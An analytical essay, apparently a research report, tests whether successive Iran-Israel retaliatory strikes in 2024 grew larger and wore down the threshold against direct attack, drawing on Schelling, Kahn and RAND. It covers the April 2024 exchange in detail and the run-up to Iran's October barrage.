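# Do Successive Retaliatory Strikes Grow Larger and Wear Down the Threshold Against Direct Attack?

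## Thresholds, symbolic retaliation and the two claims under test

For about forty-five years after Iran's 1979 revolution, Iran and Israel fought without openly attacking each other's territory. That ended in April 2024, when Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel and Israel responded with a strike inside Iran. In October, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel, and Israel struck back more heavily than it had in April.

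One explanation is that the first exchange made the second easier because leaders had done it once and survived, and the rest of the world was less shocked. Another is that each government had to hit back visibly harder than the last blow or look weak. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. They are easy to confuse because "escalation" covers any increase in the strength, scope or kind of force.

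A direct attack is an openly acknowledged or plainly attributable strike by one state's own forces on another state's territory. A round is one strike together with the other side's reply, if there is one. Symbolic retaliation is a strike meant mainly to show will and ability to an audience, with damage kept limited. A national security specialist writing in The Conversation (2024) interpreted Iran's April attack this way, arguing that Tehran cared less about physical damage than about impressing its own public and restoring deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains.

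### The covert conflict before 2024

Before 2024 Iran and Israel fought mostly through proxies and covert operations. Iran armed and supported groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza, and The Conversation also lists the bombings of Israeli targets in Argentina in 1992 and 1994 among the attacks that Iran backed. Israel mostly targeted Iran's nuclear programme. It used the Stuxnet computer worm with the United States against nuclear facilities around 2010, and its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Iranian officials also blamed it for killing several nuclear scientists, which it did not acknowledge. The targets widened under Naftali Bennett, Israel's prime minister in 2021 and 2022. In The Economist's *Israel’s prime minister explains his new approach to Iran*, he described an "Octopus Doctrine" of striking the head, Iran itself, instead of the tentacles, its proxies.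 In February 2022, after two Iranian drone attacks on Israel had failed, Israel destroyed a drone base inside Iran. *Israel destroyed hundreds of Iranian drones in attack in February* (Bar, 2022) reported that Iran retaliated the next month against alleged Israeli bases in Erbil, in Iraqi Kurdistan, rather than against Israel. Bennett admitted the Israeli strike only in December 2023, in a newspaper article that Al-Monitor (2023) summarised.

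So each side had already used force against the other's home territory before 2024, or at least tried to, which means that any line the two governments crossed in April 2024 was not simply the border.

### What makes a line a threshold

A threshold is a line that both sides can recognise, such as firing from one's own soil at the other's, and that both see as changing the kind of conflict once crossed. The standard account of why some lines work this way and others do not comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts the relevant chapter at length. Schelling argues that enemies in a limited war share an interest in keeping it limited but can rarely negotiate the limits. Each has to show through its actions what it will and won't do, and guess which limits the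 other has in mind, so the limits have to be simple. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom. Schelling applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, asking why a side that may use ten should not use eleven.

Borders have the same all-or-none quality. They are "merely lines on a map, but they are on everybody's map", and the homelands of the two main adversaries are an especially prominent example. Schelling observes that when strategists of the 1960s spoke of limited war, they usually meant a war in which both homelands stayed untouched. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the book, he adds a reason why home soil matters so much. A government has to work hard to persuade others that it would fight for a distant territory, but they readily believe it would fight for its own. The victim's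 threat to retaliate is therefore most believable when the strike is on its homeland.

RAND, an American research institute, argues in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) that all thresholds are socially constructed and exist in the minds of the participants, who need not agree about them. It gives the example of Bosnia in 1995, where NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one target because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles as a major escalation.

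While Israel said nothing about the 2022 drone-base strike, Iran was under less public pressure to reply against Israel itself, and it hit a third country instead. The strike was arguably "plainly attributable", and hence already a direct attack, because Tehran blamed Israel almost at once. But the threshold that held until April 2024 seems to have concerned acknowledged force on home soil, with acknowledgement mattering as much as location. This is an inference from how the two governments behaved, since neither wrote the rule down.

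### How precedent can weaken a threshold

If a threshold rests on what people expect, crossing it can change it. Schelling argues that not using nuclear weapons in the Korean War set a precedent, and that the years of non-use that followed became part of the reason for further non-use. Conversely, he says in Isegoria's extracts that if the United States had wanted the freedom to use nuclear weapons later, over Taiwan or Berlin, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without any military need, because the next use would then have been less surprising. RAND notes that governments sometimes try to play a threshold down so that they can cross it with milder consequences, though it thinks this is harder than building one up.

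A threshold can also erode in small steps. In an example of Schelling's, retold in the introduction to the current edition of *Arms and Influence*, parents forbid a child to go into the water. The child puts only its feet in, and the parents let that pass. Before long they are calling to it not to swim out of sight. Each step is too small to be worth a fight. Schelling called these steps "salami tactics". The years of covert conflict between Iran and Israel look a little like this, with sabotage, then killings, then an attack on a drone base.

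Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who made the "escalation ladder" famous, was more specific about numbers. In passages from *On Escalation* (1965) collected by the Hudson Institute, he expected that after two or three uses of nuclear weapons, the nuclear threshold would no longer be a strong barrier in an intense dispute. He thought runaway escalation was more likely to come at the second, third or later use than at the first. Applied to other thresholds, this prediction means that a calm end to the first exchange is weak evidence that later ones will end calmly. Kahn also doubted that conventions, once shattered, could often be restored.

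Richard Smoke's *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, defines escalation as crossing a "saliency", a conspicuous limit of the current war, when the actor cannot know the full consequences and the two sides' moves may combine to bring on further crossings. The danger lies in those further crossings. Smoke tested the idea on five older wars, from the Seven Years' War to the Spanish Civil War. The Kirkus reviewer complained that the book offered no general theory, only advice to study the framework of each conflict. The complaint is fair, because Smoke explains how one crossing might lead to another but gives little help in predicting when it will.

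Erosion may not be automatic, and Kahn did not think it was. In passages selected by the Hudson Institute, he expects governments with good control of their forces to become extraordinarily cautious after a nuclear exchange, and he sets out the argument that each repeated punishment of aggressors would strengthen deterrence. If that argument held for conventional strikes, a second direct attack would make a third less likely. The New Statesman, discussing Kahn's ladder in connection with the war in Ukraine, points out that states can also climb down it. The larger difficulty in applying Kahn here is that he was writing about the nuclear threshold, which he considered clearer than any other line available once a war had begun. The threshold for conventional strikes across a border is less clear, because a strike can range from one drone to five hundred missiles, and a government can deny launching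 a single drone.

### Two claims that come apart

Normalization is the claim that each direct attack makes the next easier to order and less shocking to others. If it is true, repeated crossings weaken the threshold, an effect called threshold erosion. The Conversation's analysis raised a version of this worry in April 2024, suggesting that once the war was in the open, it might be hard to make covert again. Pressure to exceed is the claim that a reply must be visibly larger than the last strike to look forceful.

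An attack's size does not determine whether it crosses a threshold. Germany crossed one in the First World War by introducing gas. The Allies matched it without needing to go further, and by RAND's account neither side regarded the Allied gas attacks as significant further escalation. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping in the Second World War grew from near insignificance to wrecking Japan's economy without any single step that changed the terms of the war. That campaign was one-sided, so it is not evidence about replies, but it shows that force can grow a great deal without crossing a threshold. The first firebombing of Tokyo caused more death and damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet both governments saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase.

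The same split could occur between two states trading strikes. They might strike each other every few months, always with a dozen missiles, until newspapers gave the strikes less prominent coverage, which would be normalization without pressure to exceed. Or they might launch larger and larger strikes for a week, become badly frightened, and then not attack each other's territory for twenty years.

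The argument that states face pressure to exceed the strike they are answering rests on the purposes of retaliation. RAND's later study *Understanding Escalation* says that an escalatory act often provokes counter-escalation rather than a like-for-like reply, sometimes to make up for military losses and sometimes to show that the victim can match the enemy and won't let it set the terms. Following Smoke, the study adds that one side in a war will usually have some interest in escalating, since a wider or more intense war would generally improve somebody's prospects.

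In the passages in Isegoria, Schelling gives the case against escalation, which is that states tend to respond in kind because a punishment that fits the offence is easier to understand. When the United States bombed North Vietnam after the Tonkin Gulf incident of 1964, President Johnson called the response "limited and fitting", and nearly all the senators on two committees agreed that the country could not have done less and should not have done more. A government that wants to look both resolute and controlled has good reason to match the attack and then stop. But it can be unclear whether a reply matches. Later that year Syrian artillery, which had often harassed Israeli military outposts and drawn ground fire in return, fired on civilians, and Israel silenced the guns from the air. Schelling reports hearing that Israeli leaders thought a break in the Syrian routine deserved a break in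 their own. The reply was larger in that aircraft had replaced artillery, but it matched the Syrian attack in that each side had broken its routine.

The two claims lead to different expectations about a run of exchanges. If normalization is at work, then over successive exchanges:

- smaller provocations should be enough to set off a direct attack;
- the gaps between attacks should shorten;
- attackers should give less warning;
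- other governments, markets and the press should react more mildly.

Nothing in that list requires the strikes to grow. Pressure to exceed, however, implies that each reply should be larger than the strike it answers. The intended audience must also be able to see the increase, so a devastating strike that nobody hears about would not fit the claim.

The covert history complicates the test for normalization. By April 2024 the two governments knew about the drone attacks and the base strike of 2022, while most outsiders had heard only unconfirmed reports until Bennett's article. Strikes can therefore become easier to order and less shocking to others at different rates, and decision-makers may have grown used to them well before the public did.

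### A simple rule for growing strikes

A line of arithmetic shows what pressure to exceed would amount to. Let s(n) be the strength of the nth strike in an exchange, with the two sides taking turns, and let each strike be a fixed multiple k of the one before:

s(n+1) = k × s(n)

Start from a strike of strength 100. The table follows three values of k, rounded to whole numbers.

| Strike | k = 1.5 | k = 1 | k = 0.7 |
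|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 225 | 100 | 49 |
| 4 | 338 | 100 | 34 |
| 5 | 506 | 100 | 24 |

If k is 1.5, the fifth strike is about five times the size of the first, and the seventh would be about eleven times. If k is 1, the exchange could continue indefinitely at the same level, which is strict tit-for-tat. If k is 0.7, the strikes shrink, and their total never exceeds about 333, however many there are. The claim that there is pressure to exceed the previous strike means that k stays above 1.

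This is an illustration, not an established law. No one has measured a k for states, and RAND says that escalation is not open to "any sort of persuasive quantification". There is also no reason for k to be constant, and it may differ between the two sides. Suppose one state always answers with 1.5 times what it received and the other with 0.6 times. If the more forceful state opens with 100, the sequence runs 100, 60, 90, 54, 81. Each of that state's replies is larger than the strike it answers, but its own strikes shrink by a tenth each time because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. Anyone who only compared its replies with the strikes they answered would wrongly conclude that the exchange was spiralling.

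The multiple can also change from strike to strike. It may jump when a strike kills many people, and fall when missiles run short or an ally presses one side to stop. If no reply comes, it is zero. Kahn gave a reason for it to fall as strikes get bigger. In the passages the Hudson Institute quotes, he wrote that either side could usually win by increasing its effort if the other did not follow, but the fear that the other will follow or overreact holds it back. That fear presumably grows with the size of the last strike.

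### What counts as a larger strike

The rule treats strength as one number, and in practice it is several. RAND measures the intensity of a conflict by the types of weapons, the types of targets, the frequency of attacks and the number of targets. For comparing one strike with the reply to it, six measures are more useful:

- Number and type of weapons. A hundred slow drones and a hundred ballistic missiles are not the same strike.
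- Warning. An attack that the victim hears about hours or days ahead is smaller, in effect, than the same attack out of the blue. Since normalization also implies less warning, this measure cannot tell the two claims apart by itself.
- Targets: an empty field, an air base, a nuclear site, a city, a head of state.
- Damage, meaning what the strike destroyed and not what the attacker aimed at.
- Deaths, which often do more than damage to decide what a public demands next.
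- Publicity, from silence through anonymous briefings to a televised claim of responsibility.

Measures of a strike's size can point in opposite directions. Suppose one state fires 200 missiles and five get past the other's defences, and the second state then fires ten missiles that all land. The reply is a twentieth the size of the first strike by weapons fired, but twice the size by weapons landed. Each government can tell its own people that it came out ahead, and symbolic retaliation depends on both being able to do so. Anyone looking for growth in a series of strikes can usually find some measure that grew, so a claim that strikes are getting larger is much more convincing when the measure was chosen in advance and several measures agree.

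### Other reasons why strikes might grow

A second exchange between two states can be larger than the first on most of these measures without either state having felt any need to outdo the other. At least four other causes would produce the same series.

Learning from failure is probably the most mundane explanation. A government whose drones never arrived will send faster weapons next time, or more of them, so that some get through. It would do this even without an audience. If this explanation is right, the next attack should change in exactly the part that failed, such as the weapon or the timing, and grow little elsewhere.

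Strikes can grow because military opportunity has changed. If an earlier strike has destroyed a country's air defences, or a war elsewhere has crippled its allies, the next attack on it is easier and can be bigger. RAND lists such windows of opportunity and vulnerability among its sources of instability. A new opportunity should lead only the side that has it to hit harder, whereas pressure to exceed the previous strike should affect both sides. Changed opportunity can also be mistaken for normalization, since an attack that has become easier to carry out will look like a sign that leaders are less reluctant to order one.

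Higher stakes can lead a government to use more force even when it is not retaliating for the last strike. In the chapter that Isegoria excerpts, Schelling distinguishes between answering a broken rule and acting to avoid defeat. His example of the second is China's entry into the Korean War, which was meant to keep the United States from conquering all of Korea, not to answer any particular American outrage. A government that believes its survival or its main deterrent is at risk may strike far harder than before, for reasons that have little to do with its last exchange of missiles.

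Finally, a state may have aims unrelated to retaliation, such as destroying a weapons programme or bringing down a government. It may use the latest provocation as an occasion to attack, or attack without one. It then chooses the timing to suit its own plans and the targets to suit its aim. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a clear case, because there was no Iraqi strike for Israel to exceed. RAND says Israel wanted to set back Iraq's nuclear weapons work and signal that it would keep obstructing that work.

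## April 2024: the first open exchange between Iran and Israel

### The strike on Damascus

On 1 April 2024 Israeli aircraft bombed a consular building in Iran's embassy compound in Damascus, Syria. The strike killed seven officers of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that controls most of Iran's missiles and drones. Its target was Mohammad Reza Zahedi, who commanded the IRGC's foreign arm, the Quds Force, in Syria and Lebanon. *Iran Has Retaliated Against Israel* (Young, 2024) names two other generals among the dead: Zahedi's chief of staff and the commander for Palestine. Israel did not claim the strike.

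Israel expected the strike to provoke only a limited response. According to The Irish Times' *Israeli miscalculation leads to drastic change in long-simmering conflict with Iran* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, planning had begun two months earlier and the war cabinet approved the strike on 22 March. Internal defence records listed the Iranian responses that Israel thought possible. These included small attacks by proxies and a small attack from Iran itself, but nothing on the scale of what followed, according to a fuller text of the investigation in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Israel told the United States only moments before the bombs fell. US defence secretary Lloyd Austin later complained that this had left no time to strengthen the defences of US forces in the region.

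Earlier killings help explain the misjudgement. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strike, counterstrike*, Israel had ordered targeted killings of enemy personnel abroad scores of times in recent years, and Iran had done little visible in response. Each unanswered strike seems to have made the next one easier to approve. This looks like normalization, though of killings in Syria and not yet of direct attacks. The same killings seem to have had the opposite effect in Tehran. RANE, a risk-analysis company, argued that Iran saw Israel increasingly ignoring Iran's existing red line and decided that it needed a firmer one. If RANE is right, the attacker's growing ease with such strikes is a poor guide to what the victim will tolerate.

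An embassy compound remains the host country's soil, so the strike was not, strictly, an attack on Iranian territory. Iran treated it as one.

### Twelve days of deliberation and warning

Iran vowed retaliation the same day but took twelve days to carry it out. Iran International's *Debate Continues In Tehran About How To Respond To Israel* (2024) described the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as choosing between restraint and a forceful attack that might draw in the United States. On 5 April, Weinthal (2024) reported in *Israeli Experts See No Direct Iranian Retaliatory Action* that veteran Israeli experts doubted Khamenei would strike Israel directly.

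By then Iranian officials were describing the attack they had in mind. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, April 5, 2024* (2024) reported that two had told Reuters the response would be "limited and aimed at deterrence", and that another claimed Iran had warned the United States to step aside. On 7 April the foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, met his counterpart from Oman, which often carries messages between Iran and the West. A diplomat told the New York Times that Amir-Abdollahian's message was that Iran had to strike back but would keep its attack contained.

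Accounts differ on how specific the warnings became. Amir-Abdollahian said afterwards that Iran had given its neighbours and the United States 72 hours' notice. In Al Arabiya's *Iran's advance notice possibly mitigated escalation risks* (2024), a Reuters report, Iraqi sources say that Baghdad knew at least three days ahead and learned the exact timing some hours before, which let it close its airspace. A Jordanian official says that Iran summoned Arab envoys on the Wednesday before the attack. A senior American official called the claim of 72 hours' notice "absolutely not true" and said that Tehran had given no list of targets to evacuate. Both accounts may be largely accurate, since Iran could have told its neighbours that an attack was coming without formally notifying Washington, which would have heard anyway.

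### The attack of 13–14 April

Iranian state television showed the IRGC's commander, Hossein Salami, giving the order by telephone for the operation, which Iran named "True Promise". Videos analysed for *As Iran threatens Israel, the danger of Tehran's long-vaunted missile program*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, show launches from the outskirts of at least seven Iranian cities. Iran launched the drones first because they needed hours to reach Israel. Cruise missiles followed, and then ballistic missiles, which needed only minutes. Iran's allies in the region also fired weapons. American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped Israel shoot the weapons down.

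The usual figures for the attack come from the Israeli military. Its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, counted 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, and said that the defenders had intercepted 99% of them, as Gambrell (2024) reported for the Associated Press. The New York Times reported 185 drones, three dozen cruise missiles and 110 ballistic missiles. These totals are close, so the disagreement about how many weapons got through matters more than the one about how many were fired.

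The Israeli military acknowledged four hits at Nevatim, an air base in the southern desert, which is one more than a literal 99% interception rate would allow for about 320 weapons. According to the military's account in Fabian's *IDF says air base hit in Iran attack running as usual*, one landed near a runway, one near a building and two in open areas. Another missile struck a road near Mount Hermon in the north, according to The Times of Israel's *IAF fighter jets down Iranian drones; footage shows minor damage to airbase*. A senior American official counted nine hits on air bases. In the version carried by Israel National News, five landed at Nevatim and four at a second southern base, which other accounts identify as Ramon. Iran claimed more hits, including seven on Ramon.

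The 99% interception figure also includes weapons that nobody shot down. American officials told the Associated Press that half of Iran's missiles had failed at launch or crashed on the way, and the agency concluded that the Israeli claim "appeared to be an exaggeration". Nine hits are just under 3% of all 320 weapons, but 7.5% of the 120 ballistic missiles. If half of those ballistic missiles failed, nine of the remaining 60 got through, or 15%. That last figure is rough and combines estimates from different sources, but it is a better guide than the 99% figure to what a salvo of better-built missiles might achieve.

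Israeli statements also conflict on how many weapons entered Israel. In the briefing reported in i24NEWS's *IDF says 99 percent of launches intercepted, Iran's attack 'failed'*, Hagari said that no drones or cruise missiles and only a few ballistic missiles had crossed into Israeli territory. Israeli officials told the New York Times that 75 weapons had entered Israeli airspace, where the defenders shot down most of them.

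Iran claimed to have significantly damaged an intelligence base in the Israeli-occupied Golan Heights, but Israeli and American accounts describe little damage anywhere. An American official listed damage to a C-130 transport aircraft, an unused runway and some empty storage buildings. No one in Israel died, but falling shrapnel seriously wounded a seven-year-old Bedouin girl, and medics treated 31 other people for minor injuries or anxiety.

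### Whether Iran meant the attack to fail

The long warning and light damage gave reason to suspect that the attack was for show. The analysis in The Conversation treated physical damage as a secondary aim, and Iranian officials told the New York Times that they had designed the attack to do limited harm. Several facts support the officials' account. Iran said it was aiming only at the military sites behind the Damascus strike, and it asked the United States to stay out. On the night of the attack, Iran's mission to the United Nations announced that the matter could "be deemed concluded", in a message quoted in the Stimson Center's *How to Prevent All-Out War Between Iran and Israel*. Iranian officials had also been promising a limited strike for more than a week, so they can't have invented the claim afterward to excuse a failure.

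However, a limited attack can still be meant to succeed. Carter and Kagan (2024), in *Iran's Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now*, argued from the attack's structure that Iran had designed it "to succeed, not to fail". Iran launched the drones well ahead of the missiles, very probably so that everything would reach Israel's defences at about the same time. Russia had often done this in Ukraine, using slow weapons to distract the defenders while ballistic missiles came through. In recent large strikes Ukraine had intercepted only about 16% of Russia's ballistic missiles. Iranian planners would have expected Israel to do better, but not to stop over 90% of a salvo far larger than any that Russia had fired. On this account, they underestimated the advantage of distance. Israel and its allies had about 1,000 kilometres in which to shoot down the drones and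 cruise missiles, so these did not distract Israel's defences from the ballistic missiles.

Fabian Hinz, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told the Associated Press that the attack "was very clearly not something symbolic". American officials said Iran had intended it to be highly destructive, though they had an interest in making the defence look impressive.

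The points of impact are weaker evidence of Iran's intentions than they first appear. Analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies assumed that Iran had been aiming at the F-35 hangars at Nevatim, and measured how far from them the missiles had landed. The average miss was about 1.2 kilometres, which suggests that the Emad missile is much less accurate than experts had thought. But this calculation takes Iran's intention for granted, and if Iran had aimed at open ground, the same craters would imply a more accurate missile. The assumption is still reasonable, because in February Iranian television had broadcast a film of missiles destroying a mock-up of those hangars.

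The evidence suggests that Iran limited the attack's targets and duration but intended it to get through the defences. If Iran had wanted only a display, it could have sent the drones without the 120 ballistic missiles. Carter and Kagan think Iran wanted to cause significant damage, but not enough to provoke a massive Israeli response. True Promise was therefore only partly symbolic. Iran meant the attack to be seen and limited the damage it sought, but its planning only partly explains why the damage was so slight. Israel's defences and Iran's unreliable missiles account for much of it.

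### Israel's reply near Isfahan

Israeli leaders came close to ordering widespread strikes on Iran that same night, according to the New York Times. Ynetnews' *Israel restrained extensive strike on Iran to avoid war, report says* summarises a later Times report on why they did not. They had considered bombing several military targets across Iran, including some near Tehran. President Biden then told the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that because the defence had worked, there was no reason to escalate. Israel planned a smaller strike for the Monday but put it off at the last minute for fear that Hezbollah would step up its attacks.

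Israel struck early on Friday 19 April. Aircraft several hundred miles west of Iran fired a few missiles, while small quadcopter drones confused the air defences. One missile hit an S-300 air-defence battery at an air base near Isfahan, in central Iran, that helped protect Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Israeli officials said they had destroyed a second missile in flight once the first had hit, to avoid doing too much damage, but a Western source suggested that it might have malfunctioned. An American official quoted by The Jerusalem Post (2024) said that Israel meant to signal what it could do, not to escalate.

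Israel never officially claimed the strike, and Iran played it down. A spokesman for Iran's space agency described a failed attempt to fly quadcopters, which Amir-Abdollahian compared to children's toys, as ABC News' *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan* reported. The satellite photos show burn marks around the battery's radar. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tried to cover up damage of alleged Israeli strikes*, imagery shared by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, showed that the strike had destroyed the radar. The defence publication Janes has since treated the radar's destruction as established.

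In *Images disprove claims Iran's air defenses were damaged in suspected Israeli attacks* (2024), Iran's state news agency, IRNA, said that the dark patch was the radar's shadow and cited a CNN report that had found no extensive damage at the base. But in the passage IRNA quotes, CNN also warns that this kind of image cannot show burn scars. The denial is not credible as a damage report, but it made it easier for Tehran to overlook the attack. Israeli officials told the New York Times that their silence was meant to let Tehran do so. Tehran did overlook it, and a senior Iranian official told Reuters that there was no plan to retaliate.

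### Whether each strike exceeded the last

The three strikes compare as follows on the six measures of size set out earlier.

| | Israel in Damascus, 1 April | Iran, 13–14 April | Israel near Isfahan, 19 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Reportedly two F-35 aircraft | About 320 drones and missiles | A few missiles and small drones |
| Warning | None to Iran | Days, though the detail is disputed | None reported to Iran |
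| Target | Consular building in a third country | Military sites in Israel | Air-defence radar in Iran |
| Damage | Building destroyed | Minor, by Israeli and American accounts | Radar damaged or destroyed |
| Deaths | Seven IRGC officers and several others | None | None reported |
| Publicity | Unclaimed | Order shown on state television | Unclaimed |

Iran's attack involved more weapons and publicity than the Damascus strike and moved the fighting onto Israeli soil, but it killed far fewer people. Salami called it a response "at the same level", which is at least arguable if one weighs the deaths of three generals against the launch of 120 ballistic missiles that killed nobody.

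Israel replied with fewer weapons, against fewer targets and with less publicity than Iran. In the simple rule for growing strikes, the multiple would be about one hundredth if measured by weapons fired, but probably above one if measured by damage, because the Associated Press judged that the loss of the radar was far more damaging than the whole Iranian barrage. But Israel chose not to point to the greater damage from its strike, and Iran insisted that the strike had not happened, so neither public was shown a larger blow. The outcome therefore counts against the idea that each side feels pressure to exceed the previous strike.

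Israel's deliberations are less clear evidence than its limited reply against the idea that retaliatory strikes grow larger. Israeli leaders felt they had to respond, and some wanted a heavy strike. In private they stressed how much Iran had launched, while Biden stressed how little of it had landed. US pressure and the successful defence led Israel to choose a smaller reply. If 30 missiles had hit Nevatim, or one had hit an apartment block, Israel would probably have struck more than a single radar.

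### Iran's "new equation"

Iran meant True Promise to change the rules, and said so the next morning in statements collected in The Iran Primer's *Tehran*. Salami declared "a new equation": from then on, Iran would respond from its own territory to any Israeli assault on its people, property or interests. Before April, it had left most such attacks unanswered or used proxies. This policy would have normalized direct attack by making it the ordinary reply to a killing in Syria.

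Other officials went further and promised a bigger reply next time, which few governments have done so openly. Mohammad Bagheri, chief of staff of the armed forces, said that if Israel acted against Iran in Syria or anywhere else, "our next operation will be much larger". President Ebrahim Raisi promised a "severe, widespread and painful response" to the smallest action against Iranian interests. In a letter to the UN secretary-general, Iran disclaimed any wish for escalation but said that another Israeli attack would bring a stronger response.

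Five days after Salami and Bagheri spoke, Israel hit a military base inside Iran, and Iran launched nothing in response. Taken literally, the equation failed its first test. A more charitable reading is that Iran formally kept the rule by denying that anything had happened that called for a reply, and that Israel's silence made the denial possible. Both readings suggest that Iran could set aside its public threats when carrying them out looked dangerous and the other side had left it a way to avoid doing so. On 21 April Khamenei called the argument over how many of Iran's missiles had hit their targets a matter of "secondary importance". He said the main point was that the will of the Iranian nation and its armed forces had emerged on the international stage.

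Israel said less in public because it had not claimed the strike. Its officials told the New York Times that Israel had shown Iran it could hit the defences around Iranian nuclear sites without entering Iranian airspace. RANE described the two governments' positions as convenient opposites, with Iran calling the Isfahan strike ineffective and Israel holding that it had restored deterrence.

### Public opinion

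If governments escalate to satisfy their publics, those publics should want escalation, but Israelis were divided. In *Israeli public attitudes towards the Iran campaign*, Nir, Shapira and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,466 Jewish Israelis on 14 and 15 April, between Iran's attack and Israel's reply. When asked to choose, 52% preferred not to respond, so as to end the round, and 48% preferred to respond even if that prolonged it. Most (74%) opposed a counterattack if it would damage Israel's security alliance with the countries that had helped defend it. Only 28% supported action until the Iranian threat was gone even at the risk of all-out war.

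Those who did want a response often wanted a big one. More than a third of them favoured a strategic move to remove Iran's nuclear threat, and about a fifth favoured a campaign to overthrow the regime. Both goals were separate from answering the missile attack, which only provided an opportunity to pursue them. The questions also mentioned a drawback to each option, a longer round of fighting or a damaged alliance, and a question that simply asked about hitting back might have drawn more support. The survey left out Israel's Arab citizens. Even so, the results give little evidence that the public would have punished Netanyahu for a small strike.

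Support for the original killing was broader. According to The Jerusalem Post, an Israel Democracy Institute survey conducted from 14 to 17 April found that most Israelis backed the Damascus strike, even though Iran had just retaliated for it.

The evidence for Iran is less direct. *Iranian Public Opinion in the Early Days of the Pezeshkian Administration* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) reports telephone surveys of about 1,000 Iranians each in March and October 2024. In October, seven in ten said that Iran should punish violations of its waters or airspace rather than put avoiding escalation first, a somewhat more cautious result than in March. A quarter said that if they could change one thing about Iran they would make it safer, almost twice as many as in March. These figures suggest a public that supported retaliation and was becoming more frightened. But the October interviews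 took place after Iran's second barrage, so they cannot isolate the effect of the April exchange.

Polls of Iranians on nuclear weapons disagree. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A majority of Iranians now favor possessing nuclear weapons* (2024) put support at 67% even before the Damascus strike, and judged that the April exchange had made only a limited difference. Gallagher and colleagues found a majority still opposed to possessing them in March and an even split by October. The surveys were taken close together and differ widely, which is a reason not to rely on small changes in either.

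### What analysts expected

Some observers thought that Iran had blundered. *The U.S. Prevented War, Yet Iran's Strategic Decision-Making Process Remains Flawed*, published by AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, argued that the war in Gaza had been turning international opinion against Israel and that Iran's attack interrupted this shift. Paul Salem of the Middle East Institute, quoted in The Iran Primer's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*, said that by attacking openly, Iran had given up some of the protection that relying on proxies had given its own territory, and that its leaders might eventually regret it.

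Forecasts of Iran's next move differed. The Conversation's analyst thought Iran would more likely return to working through proxies and reserve open attacks for occasional displays of resolve. Carter and Kagan predicted that Iran would study the failure and design a strike better able to penetrate Israel's defenses. Their forecast assumes only that Iranian planners want their missiles to get through, not that they feel pressure to outdo the previous strike.

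RANE's assessment of 30 April came closest to combining the two claims. In its view, the two governments had broken a taboo and found that they could tolerate strikes on military targets that killed no one and did little damage. Having avoided war once, each might now believe that it could do so again, and RANE warned that this confidence could lead them into the war they wanted to avoid. It added that next time both sides might decide they needed more force to restore deterrence, which would leave more room for miscalculation. RANE thought a repeat "entirely possible", and said that an Israeli invasion of southern Lebanon was one way it might begin.

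## October 2024: Iran's ballistic barrage and Israel's heavier reply

### Three killings and a two-month delay

After the strike near Isfahan, more than five months passed before Iran or Israel openly attacked the other's territory again, but the rest of their conflict continued. On 31 July 2024 a bomb in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, who was there for the inauguration of Iran's new president, Masoud Pezeshkian. According to USIP's *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel*, the killers had reportedly smuggled the bomb into his lodgings before he arrived. Hours earlier, an Israeli air strike in Beirut had killed Fouad Shukr, a senior official of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. A few days before that, a Hezbollah rocket had killed twelve children and teenagers in the Golan Heights.

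Under the "new equation" that Iran had announced in April, the killing of a guest of the state in its capital clearly called for a strike from Iranian soil. Khamenei promised one, but Iran did not launch it in August or most of September. In *Iran Is at a Strategic Crossroads*, Nicole Grajewski (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, gives two reasons for the delay. Iran was waiting for talks on a ceasefire in Gaza, because a ceasefire might stop Israel's campaign against Iran's allies at less risk than a missile strike. Many in Tehran also suspected that Israel wanted to provoke a war between Iran and the United States. Hezbollah stopped waiting in late August and fired more than 300 rockets at Israel on its own.

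In September Israel shifted its main effort to Hezbollah. On the 17th and 18th, thousands of the group's pagers and walkie-talkies exploded, killing at least 37 people and injuring about 3,600, according to USIP. On the 27th, Israeli aircraft bombed Hezbollah's underground headquarters in Beirut. The strike killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and Abbas Nilforoushan, the IRGC's deputy commander of operations.

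Even then a direct attack did not look certain. On 30 September Iran's foreign ministry said that Iran would send no forces to Lebanon or Gaza. RANE cites a report from the same day that Hezbollah had asked Iran to avenge Nasrallah and that Iran had put off doing so, which Iranian officials denied. Iran fired the missiles on the evening of 1 October, four days after Nasrallah's death, whereas it had waited twelve days to retaliate for the Damascus strike.

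The IRGC said that it had held back after Haniyeh's death and changed course after the other two. By then, critics at home were arguing that a harder response to Haniyeh's killing might have saved Nasrallah. Grajewski also describes a growing belief among Iran's commanders that Israel would move on from Lebanon to Syria, then Iraq, then Iran itself. PISM's *Iran and Israel Escalating to a New Level* (2024), an analysis from a Polish foreign-policy institute, adds that Iranian leaders had personal and family ties to some of the dead Hezbollah men, which they never had with Hamas. On the day of the barrage, Israeli troops were also beginning a ground operation in southern Lebanon, the trigger RANE had named in April.

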